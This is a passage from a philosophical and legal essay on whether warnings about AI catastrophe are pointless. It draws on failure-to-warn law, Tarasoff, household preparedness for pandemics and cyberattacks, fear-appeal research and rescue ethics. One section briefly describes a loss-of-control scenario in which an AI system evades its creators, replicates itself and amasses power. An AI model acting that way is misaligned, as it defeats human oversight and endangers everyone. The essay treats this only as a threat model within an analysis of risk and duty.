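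The January notice was useful because it alerted governments and space agencies while there was time to plan a mission, should one prove necessary. Someone who accepts step 2 would still have to call it premature, because it gave people no means of protecting themselves. In the United States, the appendices to the *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols* (2021) include an example notification and answers to questions about an impact, so officials there had prepared to tell the public.

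A defender of Sommer can correctly reply that 2024 YR4 was never an unavoidable catastrophe. The thresholds therefore do not show that he was wrong about a comet that will certainly kill everyone in three months, but they do show that the people who issue asteroid warnings reject step 2 for every lesser hazard.

### A warning that might reduce the risk

American law gives step 2 more support. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American case law called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Section 18 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm covers failure to warn. People whose conduct creates a risk can be negligent for not warning of it if they know or have reason to know that the risk exists and that those who encounter it will be unaware of it, and if "a warning might be effective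 in reducing the risk".

This is a weak efficacy condition. "Might be effective" is weaker than the "likely" in the four-part formula for rescue, and much weaker than De George's requirement of strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. A warning with a 10% chance of working would seem to meet it.

The section is less clear about who has to reduce the risk. It refers to people who encounter the danger without knowing about it, which suggests that the warning is meant to help them protect themselves. But the requirement mentions only a lower risk. A father who reads the label on a bottle of bleach may lock it away from his toddler, who can't read. The warning then protects the child through the father's action, which the wording doesn't rule out.

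Section 18 applies only to people who create a risk, as the man in the old English case did when he dug a hole in the highway. The Minnesota Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Domagala v. Rolland* (2011), a case about a landscaping accident. Eric Rolland was shaking debris out of a skid loader, a small digging machine, while its bucket hung from a single pin. Bradley Domagala walked up and released the jammed lever. The bucket fell on his foot, and he lost three toes. The trial judge told the jury that Rolland had no duty to warn. The Supreme Court found this instruction misleading and ordered a new trial, because someone who creates a foreseeable danger must take reasonable care, which may include giving a warning.

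The court contrasted this with its earlier decision in *Harper v. Herman*, in which a guest dived from a boat into shallow water and was left quadriplegic. A warning might have prevented the injury, but the boat's owner had no legal duty to give one because the two had no special relationship and the owner had not created the risk. A bystander in Minnesota may therefore have no legal duty to warn even when a warning would be effective.

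Someone who did create the danger still has a duty of care when a warning would be ineffective. In one of the older cases that the Minnesota court cited, a golfer hit balls on a practice range while a caddy was on the fairway. He should have warned the caddy or stopped hitting until the caddy was safe. If the caddy had been deaf, a shout would have been useless, and the golfer would have had to wait. Section 18 similarly provides that a person who has given an adequate warning may still have to take further precautions if it is foreseeable that some risk will remain. If an AI company's warnings could not protect the public, its duty of care would require it to reduce the danger in some other way.

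### Would the person have listened?

Product law comes closest to step 2. People who sue a manufacturer over an inadequate warning must normally show that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. This is hard to prove, since it depends on what someone would have done with a different label. Many American courts therefore apply a *heeding presumption*, under which they presume that the injured person would have followed an adequate warning unless the manufacturer produces evidence that he would not have. ALFA International's *What is the "Heeding Presumption" in Products Liability Warnings Cases?* traces the rule to a comment in the Second Restatement about the opposite case, which allowed a seller who *had* given a warning to assume that the buyer would read and heed it.

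Under this rule, no one is liable for failing to give a warning that would not have prevented the injury. But the courts presume that a warning would have worked, instead of making the victim prove it. If they treated warnings about AI the same way, a company that had kept quiet would have to show that a warning would have failed, which would make inefficacy much harder to use as an excuse.

Product cases also make step 2 look more obvious than it is, because usually one injured user sues one seller and the court has to decide whether that user would have escaped injury if warned. Courts rarely consider whether a warning might have protected everyone by leading a regulator to ban the product.

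### Choosing a risk that nobody can remove

Geistfeld (1997), in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, distinguishes product warnings that only recommend a precaution from those that do more. He illustrates the first kind, which is the usual one, with a study of drain cleaner. Wearing rubber gloves lowers the risk of a serious burn by about six in 100,000. Once people knew this, 82% said they would wear gloves, although they put the nuisance at 17 cents a bottle. The warning helps because people can act on it while using the product.

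Other risks remain however carefully someone uses a product. By one estimate, one in 2,000 women who take the contraceptive pill goes to hospital each year with a blood clot. Telling a woman about this risk helps her decide whether to take the pill, even though it does not make the pill safer. Geistfeld gives the example of a product with an unavoidable 1% chance of causing $1,000 of damage. The risk adds $10 to the real cost, so a buyer who would otherwise gain $6 from the product should not buy it, but one who would otherwise gain $30 should.

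Refusing a product is a protective action, so the first buyer fits step 2. The second buyer knows about the risk and takes it anyway. On Geistfeld's economic account, a warning is worth having only if it could change people's decisions, so she gains nothing from it if she would have bought the product regardless. Madden (1998), in *The Products Liability Restatement Warning Obligations*, describes a second purpose of product warnings, which he calls informed consent: a person is entitled to choose for herself whether a product's benefits justify its dangers. On this view, a warning can serve its purpose even if she buys the product and it injures her.

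The best-known statement of this idea is in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case brought by an insulation worker who had breathed asbestos dust for decades. The federal appeals court held that a duty to warn arises whenever a reasonable person would want to know of a risk "in order to decide whether to expose himself to it".

The heeding presumption matters most for these unavoidable risks. A woman who has had a blood clot can say she would have refused the pill, but she usually has no evidence except her word, and many women who know the risk still take the pill. If courts demanded better proof, Geistfeld argues, victims would rarely win such cases and manufacturers would have too little reason to disclose the risk. He thinks courts could drop the presumption for precautions such as gloves without removing the incentive to warn users to take them.

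Informed choice does not require sellers to disclose everything. The Third Restatement's volume on products generally requires no warning of obvious risks, such as the risk that a knife will cut. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted it, feared that consumers who saw too many nearly useless warnings would stop reading any of them. This resembles Sommer's worry about false alarms, but the harm is lost attention instead of panic. Geistfeld agrees that reading a warning takes effort, so if 99% of buyers already understand a risk, the benefit to the other 1% may not justify making everyone read about it. Rheingold and Feinglass (1997), in *Risk-Utility Analysis in the Failure to Warn Context*, reply that adding a warning costs very little even in marginal cases, and that both the value of a warning and the harm of too much information are hard to measure.

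### Threats to airline passengers

A US statute on air travel, 49 U.S.C. 44905, treats passengers' ability to protect themselves as one consideration among several in deciding whether to warn them of a threat. It grew out of the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, which killed 270 people. Sixteen days earlier, an anonymous caller had told the US embassy in Helsinki that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States. The embassy in Moscow passed the threat on to its staff, but no one told the airline's ordinary passengers. Investigators later concluded that the call was a hoax and its timing a coincidence. Many of the victims' families were still angry that officials had told some travellers and not others.

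The statute requires the President to develop guidelines for telling the public about threats to civil aviation. They must take into account:

- how specific the threat is
- how credible the intelligence is
- whether the authorities can counter the threat effectively
- the need to protect intelligence sources and methods
- whether to cancel the flight instead of issuing a notice
- whether passengers and crew could reduce the risk to themselves after a notice
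- any other factors that the head of the Transportation Security Administration considers appropriate

The statute lists passengers' ability to protect themselves as one factor among several, not as a precondition. Almost any passenger can avoid the danger before boarding by staying at home. The factor would matter more if the threat were vague, such as a report that terrorists might attack some airline this summer, because the only sure way to avoid the risk would then be to stop flying altogether.

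Two other provisions of the statute matter for the inefficacy argument. The authorities must cancel a flight if they cannot deal with a threat well enough to keep the flight safe, so when passengers can't be protected in any other way, the government's duty is to remove the danger. The statute also prohibits officials from notifying only selected travellers unless the threat applies only to them. This fairness rule would make sense even if the notice saved nobody.

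### When nobody can refuse the risk

Of these rules, the heeding presumption comes closest to treating self-protection as the whole point of a warning, and that is because of the kind of lawsuit in which it arises. Section 18 requires only that a warning might reduce the risk. Self-protection is a factor to weigh under the aviation statute and is not required for an asteroid notice. Laws and official procedures cannot prove a moral claim, but if step 2 were as obvious as it sounds, we would expect them to follow it more closely.

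Informed choice is a different problem for the inefficacy argument, because it gives warnings a purpose even when they do not make anyone safer. It applies to AI only in a limited way, though. A woman can refuse the pill, and an insulation worker could in principle have refused to handle asbestos, but someone who never uses an AI system would be just as exposed to an AI catastrophe as a frequent user. That person might still want to know about the danger, as Clarke said he would about an asteroid, and that is a reason to inform people whether or not it protects them.

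In product liability cases, as Geistfeld explains, courts check whether a manufacturer could have made its product safer at reasonable cost. They usually leave informed buyers to judge whether the product is worth its remaining risk. This works fairly well for the contraceptive pill, because the woman who takes it bears most of the risk. It does not work for a product that could kill people who never bought it, since the buyer would be accepting the risk on their behalf.

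The nearest counterpart to informed choice is a collective decision. Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant beside a town, and an explosion would kill everyone in the town. No resident can stay there and refuse the risk individually, but together they can vote to keep the plant out. Warning them is useful because they need to know about the danger to vote sensibly. The vote is not the same as consent, because residents who vote against the plant and lose are still exposed. It would also protect them only if the company had to obey the result. A warning about AI could serve a similar purpose where voters or their representatives can stop a dangerous project, though how much it helped would depend on what they did in response.

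## What can an individual do about an AI catastrophe?

Step 3 of the inefficacy argument is that individuals cannot protect themselves from an AI catastrophe. This is true of only some catastrophes. The term covers human extinction, but also a pandemic started with an AI system's help or a cyberattack that leaves a country without power and water.

*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one person's best guess about how to prepare. Preparation helps only in the "messy middle", where things go badly wrong but a prepared household does better than an unprepared one. It is useless if everyone dies and unnecessary if life goes on much as before.

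### A pandemic

People can lower their own risk in a pandemic by avoiding others, wearing a respirator and getting vaccinated. The forum post recommends a reusable respirator with P100 filters, which costs about £20 to £40. These filters stop nearly all fine airborne particles, but air can leak in around the edges of the mask, so the wearer needs the right size, a clean shave and practice at checking the seal. It is also hard to know when to wear one if infected people spread the disease before they feel ill. The post suggests keeping one or two weeks of food, water and medicine so that a household can stay at home through the worst fortnight, but pandemics can last for years.

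Nobody can be vaccinated against an unknown virus. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and European and American regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, which was unusually fast. A virus designed to spread quickly could cause most of its deaths in less time than that. People can protect themselves by getting vaccinated only after others have developed, tested and made the vaccine.

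These measures are imperfect, but the expected-benefit version of the efficacy condition doesn't require them to be perfect. Suppose a warning reaches ten million people and one in a thousand buys a respirator. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic in which a respirator cuts its owner's risk of dying from 2% to 1%. On average, the warning saves one life. These numbers are illustrative, but a warning could plausibly do this much good, and writing it might take an afternoon.

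However, the warning would have to include the advice. The Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction does not advise people to buy respirators, and a health agency could recommend them without mentioning AI, since they work just as well against a natural virus. Mentioning AI helps only if it persuades people to follow advice they would otherwise have ignored.

### An attack on power, water or payments

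Official advice for households already covers long outages, whatever their cause. The European Commission's preparedness strategy of March 2025 encourages people to keep essential supplies for at least 72 hours. *Practical Preparedness Checklist* (Torres, 2026), a handout for an AI course at California State University, Fullerton, recommends supplies for three to seven days, including food that keeps, a gallon of drinking water per person per day, and small banknotes in case card payments fail.

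Because AI may make fraud much easier, the forum post also lists precautions against it, including unique passwords, two-factor authentication, backups and an agreed way for relatives to check that an urgent request for money is genuine.

All this would protect most people for a week. It would do little for someone who needs dialysis, or for anyone if the water stayed off for two months. Still, step 3 is false for this type of catastrophe, because a warned household can lower its own risk cheaply.

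### A loss of control

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a loss of control as an AI system evading its creators' control and acquiring resources to replicate itself and amass power. The precautions for a cyberattack would help if engineers contained the system after it had damaged the internet. If it went on to kill everyone, nothing on the lists above would help, and according to the forum post, even the most luxurious bunker would be useless.

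A bunker protects people until a temporary danger, such as fallout, has passed. It would not help against a hostile AI system that controlled everything outside, because that danger would not pass and the system might search for them. Giving up AI products would not help either.

The AI safety researcher David Krueger (2026) writes in the full title of *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that all other efforts at resilience are "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". That is true if extinction happens, but nobody buying bottled water today knows whether it will, and the water costs very little.

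Step 3 is therefore true of extinction but false of many smaller AI catastrophes. A defender could limit the argument to extinction, but it would then not excuse a company's silence about a pandemic that its model might help cause.

### General warnings and alerts

The timing of a warning also affects what people can do. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and rebuilding. TC260, a Chinese standards body, has recently adopted a similar framework for AI emergencies. A general warning issued years ahead belongs to the first phase, and an alert that an incident is about to begin or has begun belongs to the second or third.

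| Catastrophe | What a household can do after a general warning | What a household can do after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Buy a respirator and learn to fit it; store food and medicine | Stay at home; wear the respirator; get vaccinated if a vaccine exists |
| Attack on power, water or payments | Store water, food and cash; make backups | Fill containers; ration supplies; distrust urgent requests for money |
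| Loss of control that kills everyone | Nothing known | Nothing known |

People can learn from an alert where the danger is and what to do within the hour, but it comes too late for them to buy supplies that millions of others are also trying to buy. Respirators could sell out quickly in a severe pandemic, and households rushing to buy them would compete with hospitals. If people bought them steadily over several years, manufacturers would have a reason to make more. An alert about a cyberattack might not arrive if the attack had disabled the phone network, so people would need to know beforehand what to do.

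General warnings can't include a date, so the water and filters people store may expire before they are needed. People learn that an alert was false within hours or days, but someone who predicts a catastrophe "in the coming years" may go on predicting it for decades without being proved wrong.

If humans were losing control of AI systems, an alert would mainly help people who could shut them down. *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* (Maharaj, 2025) proposes off switches, AI-free safe zones, warning systems and quarantine protocols, none of which a household could set up for a whole society. Governments are also considering society-wide measures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) lists existing work on emergency powers, loss-of-control response plans and international crisis protocols, all of which are the state's responsibility.

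### Lowering the hazard instead

An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) gives "heads of household" a role in preparing for AI emergencies, alongside political leaders, scientists and farmers. A head of household can store water, but can also vote, campaign for stricter laws, or decline a job at a company that seems reckless. A forum post advises readers to spend about a week and a few hundred pounds on their own preparations, then return to preventing bad outcomes.

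An individual can try to shield herself from a catastrophe or help to prevent it. Buying a respirator lowers a woman's own risk but leaves her neighbour's almost unchanged. If she helps to elect a government that stops a dangerous project, his risk falls as much as hers, even if he does nothing.

Step 3 concerns only ways of shielding oneself, such as bunkers and respirators. One could count voting as self-protection too, since a voter's own risk falls with everyone else's, but then it would no longer be obvious that individuals can do nothing about extinction. A defender of the argument would have to show that political action is also useless, which is a claim about indirect help and joint efficacy. The comparison of bunkers and respirators doesn't support that claim.

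### How people respond to a threat they cannot reduce

A warning without useful advice might also make people worse off. The usual theory of how this happens is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Researchers still use it to study health warnings, for example about vaping in *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* and about alcohol in *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*. It has three steps:

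1. *Perceived threat.* People judge how severe the harm would be and how susceptible they are to it. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.
2. *Perceived efficacy.* If the threat frightens them, they judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. *Action or avoidance.* If they think that they can avert the danger, they try to, which Witte called danger control. If they don't, they try to get rid of the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or resenting whoever warned them. She called this fear control.

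Perceived efficacy is the audience's belief about what it can do, while the efficacy condition concerns whether the warner's act is likely to help. The two are connected because a warning that provokes only fear control gives no direct help.

Someone who reads that AI may cause human extinction, and believes it, sees the threat as the most severe possible. If the message recommends no action, the model predicts that the reader will respond with avoidance.

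Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, reach different conclusions about how poorly frightening messages work without a statement about efficacy. Both measure effects with *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants. It compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none, and averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The overall effect was 0.29, which puts the average person in the frightened group above about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that frightening messages work less well without such a statement but do not backfire.

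Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were much stricter, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, not just what they thought or intended. Six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They advised using threats only after pilot studies show that the intervention raises efficacy.

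Tannenbaum and colleagues cite this result as a negative effect of fear, although Peters and colleagues' own summary reports no effect of threat at low efficacy, rather than a harmful one. A group that included Peters, Ruiter and Kok later argued that threats without efficacy do nothing or may backfire. White and Albarracín (2018), in *Investigating Belief Falsehood*, replied that frightening messages do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. (Albarracín had also worked on the larger meta-analysis.)

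Much of the disagreement comes from the study designs. Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but they mostly compared messages with and without efficacy statements across different experiments, which may also differ in topic or audience. Peters and colleagues used studies that properly test threat and efficacy together, but had only six. Individual experiments in the larger data set gave conflicting results. In one by Wong and Cappella, with more than 250 people in each condition, a threat had no effect on intentions at low efficacy (*d* = −0.01) and a large effect at high efficacy (0.81). In one by Smalec and Klingle, a threat backfired at low efficacy (−0.60), but the experiment had only 22 people.

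Evidence that fear appeals change behaviour is weak across this research. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, and made people more likely to look for information or talk to others about vaccination. Only one study measured behaviour, and in it fear made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccine.

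Nearly all of this research concerns dangers that people can do something about. Even when a message about smoking doesn't mention how to quit, smokers know that quitting is possible. These experiments therefore probably make warnings of an unavoidable extinction look better than they are. They also measure persuasion, not distress. Where Tannenbaum and colleagues had data on felt fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation (*d* = 1.00), so a finding of "no backfire" doesn't rule out harm. Experiments with messages about AI are discussed later.

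### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, with instructions to seek shelter immediately and the words "This is not a drill." The state's emergency agency had sent the warning by mistake and took 38 minutes to send a correction.

The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, most of them probably residents, from six weeks before Hawaii's false missile alert to 18 days after it. About 3% of tweets normally contained words such as "afraid" or "worried", but about 8% did on the day of the alert (Warren, 2019, *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*). The anxiety people expressed rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the correction, according to UC Irvine (2019), where Silver works. Some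 people then doubted the correction.

Overall, anxiety took about two days to settle after the alert. It took 41 hours for people whose earlier tweets had contained no anxious words and 23 hours for those who had sometimes used them. The small group who had been most anxious beforehand used fewer such words afterwards, perhaps because the scare put their other worries in proportion. Twitter users are not typical of the population, and anxious words are an imperfect sign of anxiety. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* also describes tweets in which people blamed the authorities once they knew the alert was false.

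A general warning about AI is less frightening than a warning of a missile minutes away, but no all-clear follows it. The World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic in March 2020 may be a closer comparison. *Psychological and behavioral responses to the declaration of COVID-19 as a pandemic* found that the share of American respondents with moderate to severe anxiety rose from 19.4% before the declaration to 32.9% after it, with no significant rise in Hong Kong or Singapore. Schools and businesses were closing at about the same time, so the declaration cannot explain all of the American increase. But the contrast suggests that the same announcement can do much more harm in one place than in another.

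The efficacy condition applies to the expected help minus the expected harm, so this distress has to be subtracted. The earlier warning reached ten million people and saved one life on average. Suppose it also gave one reader in ten two anxious days, and an anxious day is worth 1% less than an ordinary one. The total loss would equal about 55 years of life, which is more than most adults have left, so the warning would do more harm than good. If it upset only one reader in a hundred, the loss would be about five and a half years and the warning would be worth giving. Clear advice increases the expected help and reduces the expected harm, because more people act and fewer are left only with fear.

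A warning of extinction gives no direct help, so if only direct help counts, any distress it causes makes it worse than silence, much as Sommer argued about the unstoppable asteroid. Indirect help could easily reverse this. If a warning lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save, on average, 8,000 of the eight billion people alive, which would far outweigh a few anxious days. But this argument requires evidence that a warning can have even that small an effect.

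## Does help count when it depends on other people acting?

A woman who cannot swim sees a man drowning and runs to tell the lifeguard, who swims out and saves him. Her help depended on the lifeguard acting, but she plainly had a duty to tell the lifeguard, and being unable to swim would not have excused her from it. The same is true of calling an ambulance or reporting a fire. Step 2 of the inefficacy argument, that a warning helps only by letting the people who hear it protect themselves, is therefore false as a claim about warnings in general.

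A defender could make the narrower claim that calling a lifeguard differs from warning about AI. Responding to calls for help is a lifeguard's job, and most lifeguards do it. The lawmakers, executives and researchers who could reduce the danger from AI are free to ignore a warning, and many people have already warned them.

### Telling whoever can prevent the harm

The Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) is the best-known legal decision on whom to warn. According to the parents of Tatiana Tarasoff, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, at a university hospital in Berkeley in August 1969 that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana. Moore asked the campus police to help confine Poddar. Officers detained him, thought he seemed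 rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tatiana. Moore's superior then ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. No one told Tatiana or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

The court held that a therapist who judges, or by professional standards should judge, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, the therapist might have to warn the victim or people likely to tell her, notify the police, or take some other reasonable step. Police can protect someone who never learns of the threat, so a duty to notify them is a duty to help indirectly.

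Moore had already told the police, and they had released Poddar. The majority held that the therapists might still be liable for failing to warn Tatiana or someone who would tell her, because they knew Poddar was free and dangerous. Justice Mosk, who agreed with part of the decision, doubted that the law should require more than telling the police. The majority's view fits the purpose of a warning better, since officers who had just let Poddar go were unlikely to do any more for Tatiana. If the first people warned do nothing, the warner should try others who could still prevent the harm.

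The court also cited older cases in which a warning to one person would have protected another. A doctor must warn a patient whose medicine makes driving dangerous, partly to protect other people on the road. In a North Dakota case, the Veterans Administration sent a mental patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer about the patient's history. The farmer let him come and go in his free time, and the patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her. The court in that case held the agency liable for her death.

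Professional bodies, including the American Psychiatric Association, argued in *Tarasoff* that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The court replied that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. It added that a therapist whose patient planned to assassinate the President would surely have to tell the authorities, even without being sure that the patient would try.

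But the legal duty in *Tarasoff* rested on the relationship between therapist and patient. The court held that the campus police, who also knew about the threat, had no duty to warn anyone because they had no such relationship with Poddar or Tatiana. A commentator worried about AI is in much the same legal position as the officers. A company that trains and runs an AI system is closer to the therapists, and it usually has far more control over the system than Moore had over an outpatient.

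### When the people in between can refuse

A warning can count as help even though lawmakers are free to ignore it. Every warning depends on someone choosing to act on it. The drivers who saw Martin Kendall waving beside the icy A413 had to decide to slow down, and the man on the cliff path has to decide to stop. If help that depended on a free choice did not count, these direct warnings would not count either.

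Other people's free choices do affect the chance of success and who is to blame for a failure. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller describes a man who alerts a lifeguard to a struggling bather. The lifeguard says he will help after he finishes his beer and sandwich, so the man dives in himself. Miller thinks the lifeguard had a duty of justice to save the bather, meaning the bather had a right to be rescued and others could enforce the duty. The man had a humanitarian duty to step in, which nobody could normally force him to perform. He may also demand that the lifeguard pay any costs of the rescue.

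Miller thinks that someone who cannot swim may threaten to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea if the swimmer refuses to help a drowning bather. Voters can similarly pressure lawmakers by threatening to vote them out, which is one reason to warn voters as well as lawmakers.

Now suppose the woman on the beach knows that this lifeguard always ignores everyone. Telling him would fail the efficacy condition, although he could easily save the man and ought to. It may seem wrong that his laziness cancels her duty to tell him. Philosophers disagree about the similar question of whether a person's own predictable failings affect what she ought to do.

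Their standard example is Professor Procrastinate, a case that Holly Smith devised in 1978. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. There are three possible outcomes:

- If she agrees and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job.
- If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job.
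- If she agrees and never writes them, the student gets no job.

She could write the comments, but if she agreed to, she would never write them. Actualists think that she ought to decline, because the result would be better than if she agreed. Jackson and Pargetter (1986) used a version of the case to defend this view in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. Possibilists think that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action available to her. They object that actualism lets her escape an obligation through her own laziness. Actualists reply that possibilism would require her to agree even if breaking her word led to a disaster.

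Woodard points out in *What's wrong with possibilism* that actualists and possibilists disagree only about the agent's own later choices. Both take predictions about other people's choices as given. So they can agree that the woman need not tell the hopeless lifeguard, and that nobody has a rescue duty to warn lawmakers who are certain to ignore the warning.

Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would be best for everyone, come closest to disagreeing. If the best rules told scientists to give warnings and lawmakers to heed them, a scientist would have to warn even lawmakers who would not listen. Woodard notes that the leading versions allow exceptions when following the rule would cause a disaster, but giving a warning that is ignored seldom causes one. Rule consequentialism could therefore support a duty to give useless warnings, but that duty would be to follow a good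 rule and would not show that the warning helped anyone.

Possibilism matters for AI when the person who could give the warning is also one of the people who would have to act on it. The head of an AI company might say that warning the public is pointless because the companies will go on building more powerful systems whatever anyone says. His prediction about his rivals is relevant on either theory. But the prediction also covers his own company, and a possibilist can reply that he could stop building these systems, so his unwillingness to stop does not excuse his silence.

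Many actualists would not excuse the executive either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them count a future act among a person's options if she would do it if she wanted to now. So if the executive would stick to a decision today to halt a project, halting it is one of his options. If he will not halt it, possibilists can say that he has a conditional obligation to do the next best thing, which might be to tell the public what he knows.

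Other people's responses are rarely certain. *Probabilism*, a paper proposing a third view, treats even the agent's own free choices as open until she makes them. For someone deciding whether to warn lawmakers, the useful question is how likely the lawmakers are to listen.

### Multiplying the chances

Needing several people to act does not make help unlikely. Suppose a man collapses with a heart attack. A passer-by who calls for help has a 99% chance of getting through, the ambulance then has a 90% chance of arriving in time, and the crew has a 30% chance of saving him. If the passer-by calls, the man's chance of survival is about 27%. These numbers are invented, but nobody would think such odds excused the passer-by from calling.

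The odds are much worse for a public warning of AI catastrophe. Suppose that a scientist publishes one, and that a catastrophe will happen unless somebody prevents it. These chances are also illustrative:

- a 20% chance that lawmakers take notice
- if they do, a 10% chance that they legislate
- if they legislate, a 10% chance that the law prevents the catastrophe

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.2%. Any ordinary probability threshold would excuse the scientist from writing. But on the expected-benefit version of the efficacy condition, a 0.2% chance of saving a thousand people saves two lives in expectation, which is more than enough to justify an afternoon's work.

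The real chance could be much lower, because lawmakers might have taken notice anyway after reading something else. If there was already a 15% chance of that, the warning adds only five percentage points, and the chance that it prevents the catastrophe falls to 0.05%. The catastrophe also might never happen. If its probability is 5%, the warning lowers it by about one in 40,000. With eight billion lives at stake, that would still save 200,000 on average, though this estimate is only as reliable as the evidence for each number.

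The calculation also leaves out other possible effects of the warning. A company might change its practices without a new law, or a researcher might start working on safety after reading it, and these chances add to the total. A bad law might make matters worse, for instance by moving development somewhere less careful, and that chance lowers the total.

The scientist could instead brief the lawmakers directly. Suppose this raises the chance that they take notice to 50%, and that adding a public warning doubles the chance that they legislate, because their constituents start asking about AI.

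| What the scientist does | Lawmakers take notice | They legislate | The law prevents the catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a warning | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Briefs lawmakers | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Does both | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% |

With these numbers, a briefing alone is two and a half times as useful as a public warning. But even if every lawmaker listened, the overall chance could not rise above 1% unless one of the later steps became more likely. A scientist who already has lawmakers' attention might do more good by helping them draft a better law, or by persuading their voters, than by briefing them again.

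Choosing the audience carefully can also reduce the harm a warning does. A scientist who finds that an AI system can help design a weapon can give the details to a regulator without publishing instructions. A private briefing also spares the public the distress of hearing about a danger they can do little about.

This gives the inefficacy argument some support. If a scientist can prevent more harm by talking to a committee than by writing for a newspaper, and has time for only one, her duty is to talk to the committee. But this cannot justify saying nothing. It also does not apply to the many people who know about AI but could never get a meeting with a lawmaker, for whom a public warning may be the best option. We would need evidence to know how often briefings have changed anything.

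### Rescues that need several people

So far we have treated the scientist as if she acted alone, but a warning usually has to work together with other people's. The four-part formula for rescue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires that a person's action be necessary and likely to prevent the harm "singly or collaboratively". Joint efficacy is the power of several people's acts together to prevent a harm that no one of them would prevent alone.

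Suppose that three people could lift a beam off an injured man, but two could not. If two are already bending down to lift it, the third must join them, and his inability to lift it alone is no excuse. If the other two have walked away and will not come back, trying to lift it is useless, and he should look for help instead. It is unclear from the formula whether the others have to be willing, but the injured man gains nothing from their ability to help if they never use it.

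It is harder to say how much each person contributes. One answer is to divide the benefit equally. In Carter's *Dilemmas*, for example, two friends who save a hundred lives together each get credit for fifty. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that dividing the benefit this way leads people to choose the wrong act.

In his example, a hundred miners are trapped in a shaft with the water rising, and four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save them. I could be one of the four, or I could go elsewhere and save ten other people on my own, in which case a fifth person would take my place on the platform. Dividing the credit equally gives me 25 lives if I join and ten if I go elsewhere, which suggests that I should join. But all 110 people live if I go elsewhere, whereas ten of them die if I join.

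The method can also go wrong in the other direction. If nobody can take my place, and I could save fifty people elsewhere, my share of the hundred miners is only 25. But if I leave the platform to save the fifty, the hundred miners will die. In both cases I should ask how many people will live if I join and how many if I don't.

The same question applies to someone deciding whether to sign a statement about AI. If hundreds of equally prominent people have signed and others are waiting to, she may do more good by spending her time on safety research. If the organisers need one more well-known scientist before a newspaper will cover it, her signature may do more good than months of research.

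### Can an act help without making a difference?

Sometimes no individual seems to make any difference. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* adapts another of Parfit's cases, in which 10,000 thirsty people lie wounded in a desert and 10,000 others each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The drivers will share out the water equally. One pint gives each wounded person an extra drop, which nobody could notice, but all the pints together would end their thirst. If every donor withholds their pint because it seems pointless, the wounded get no water.

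Shelly Kagan thinks each act in such cases has some chance of making a difference. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, and orders a new crate whenever he has sold 25 chickens. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in every 25 causes him to order 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know her place in the sequence therefore has a one in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, an average of one chicken per customer. The expected-benefit version relies on this reasoning.

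Mark Budolfson objects that real systems often have enough slack to absorb a single purchase. A shop may throw away unsold chickens without changing its next order, so the chance that one customer affects a farm may be far too small to matter in practice.

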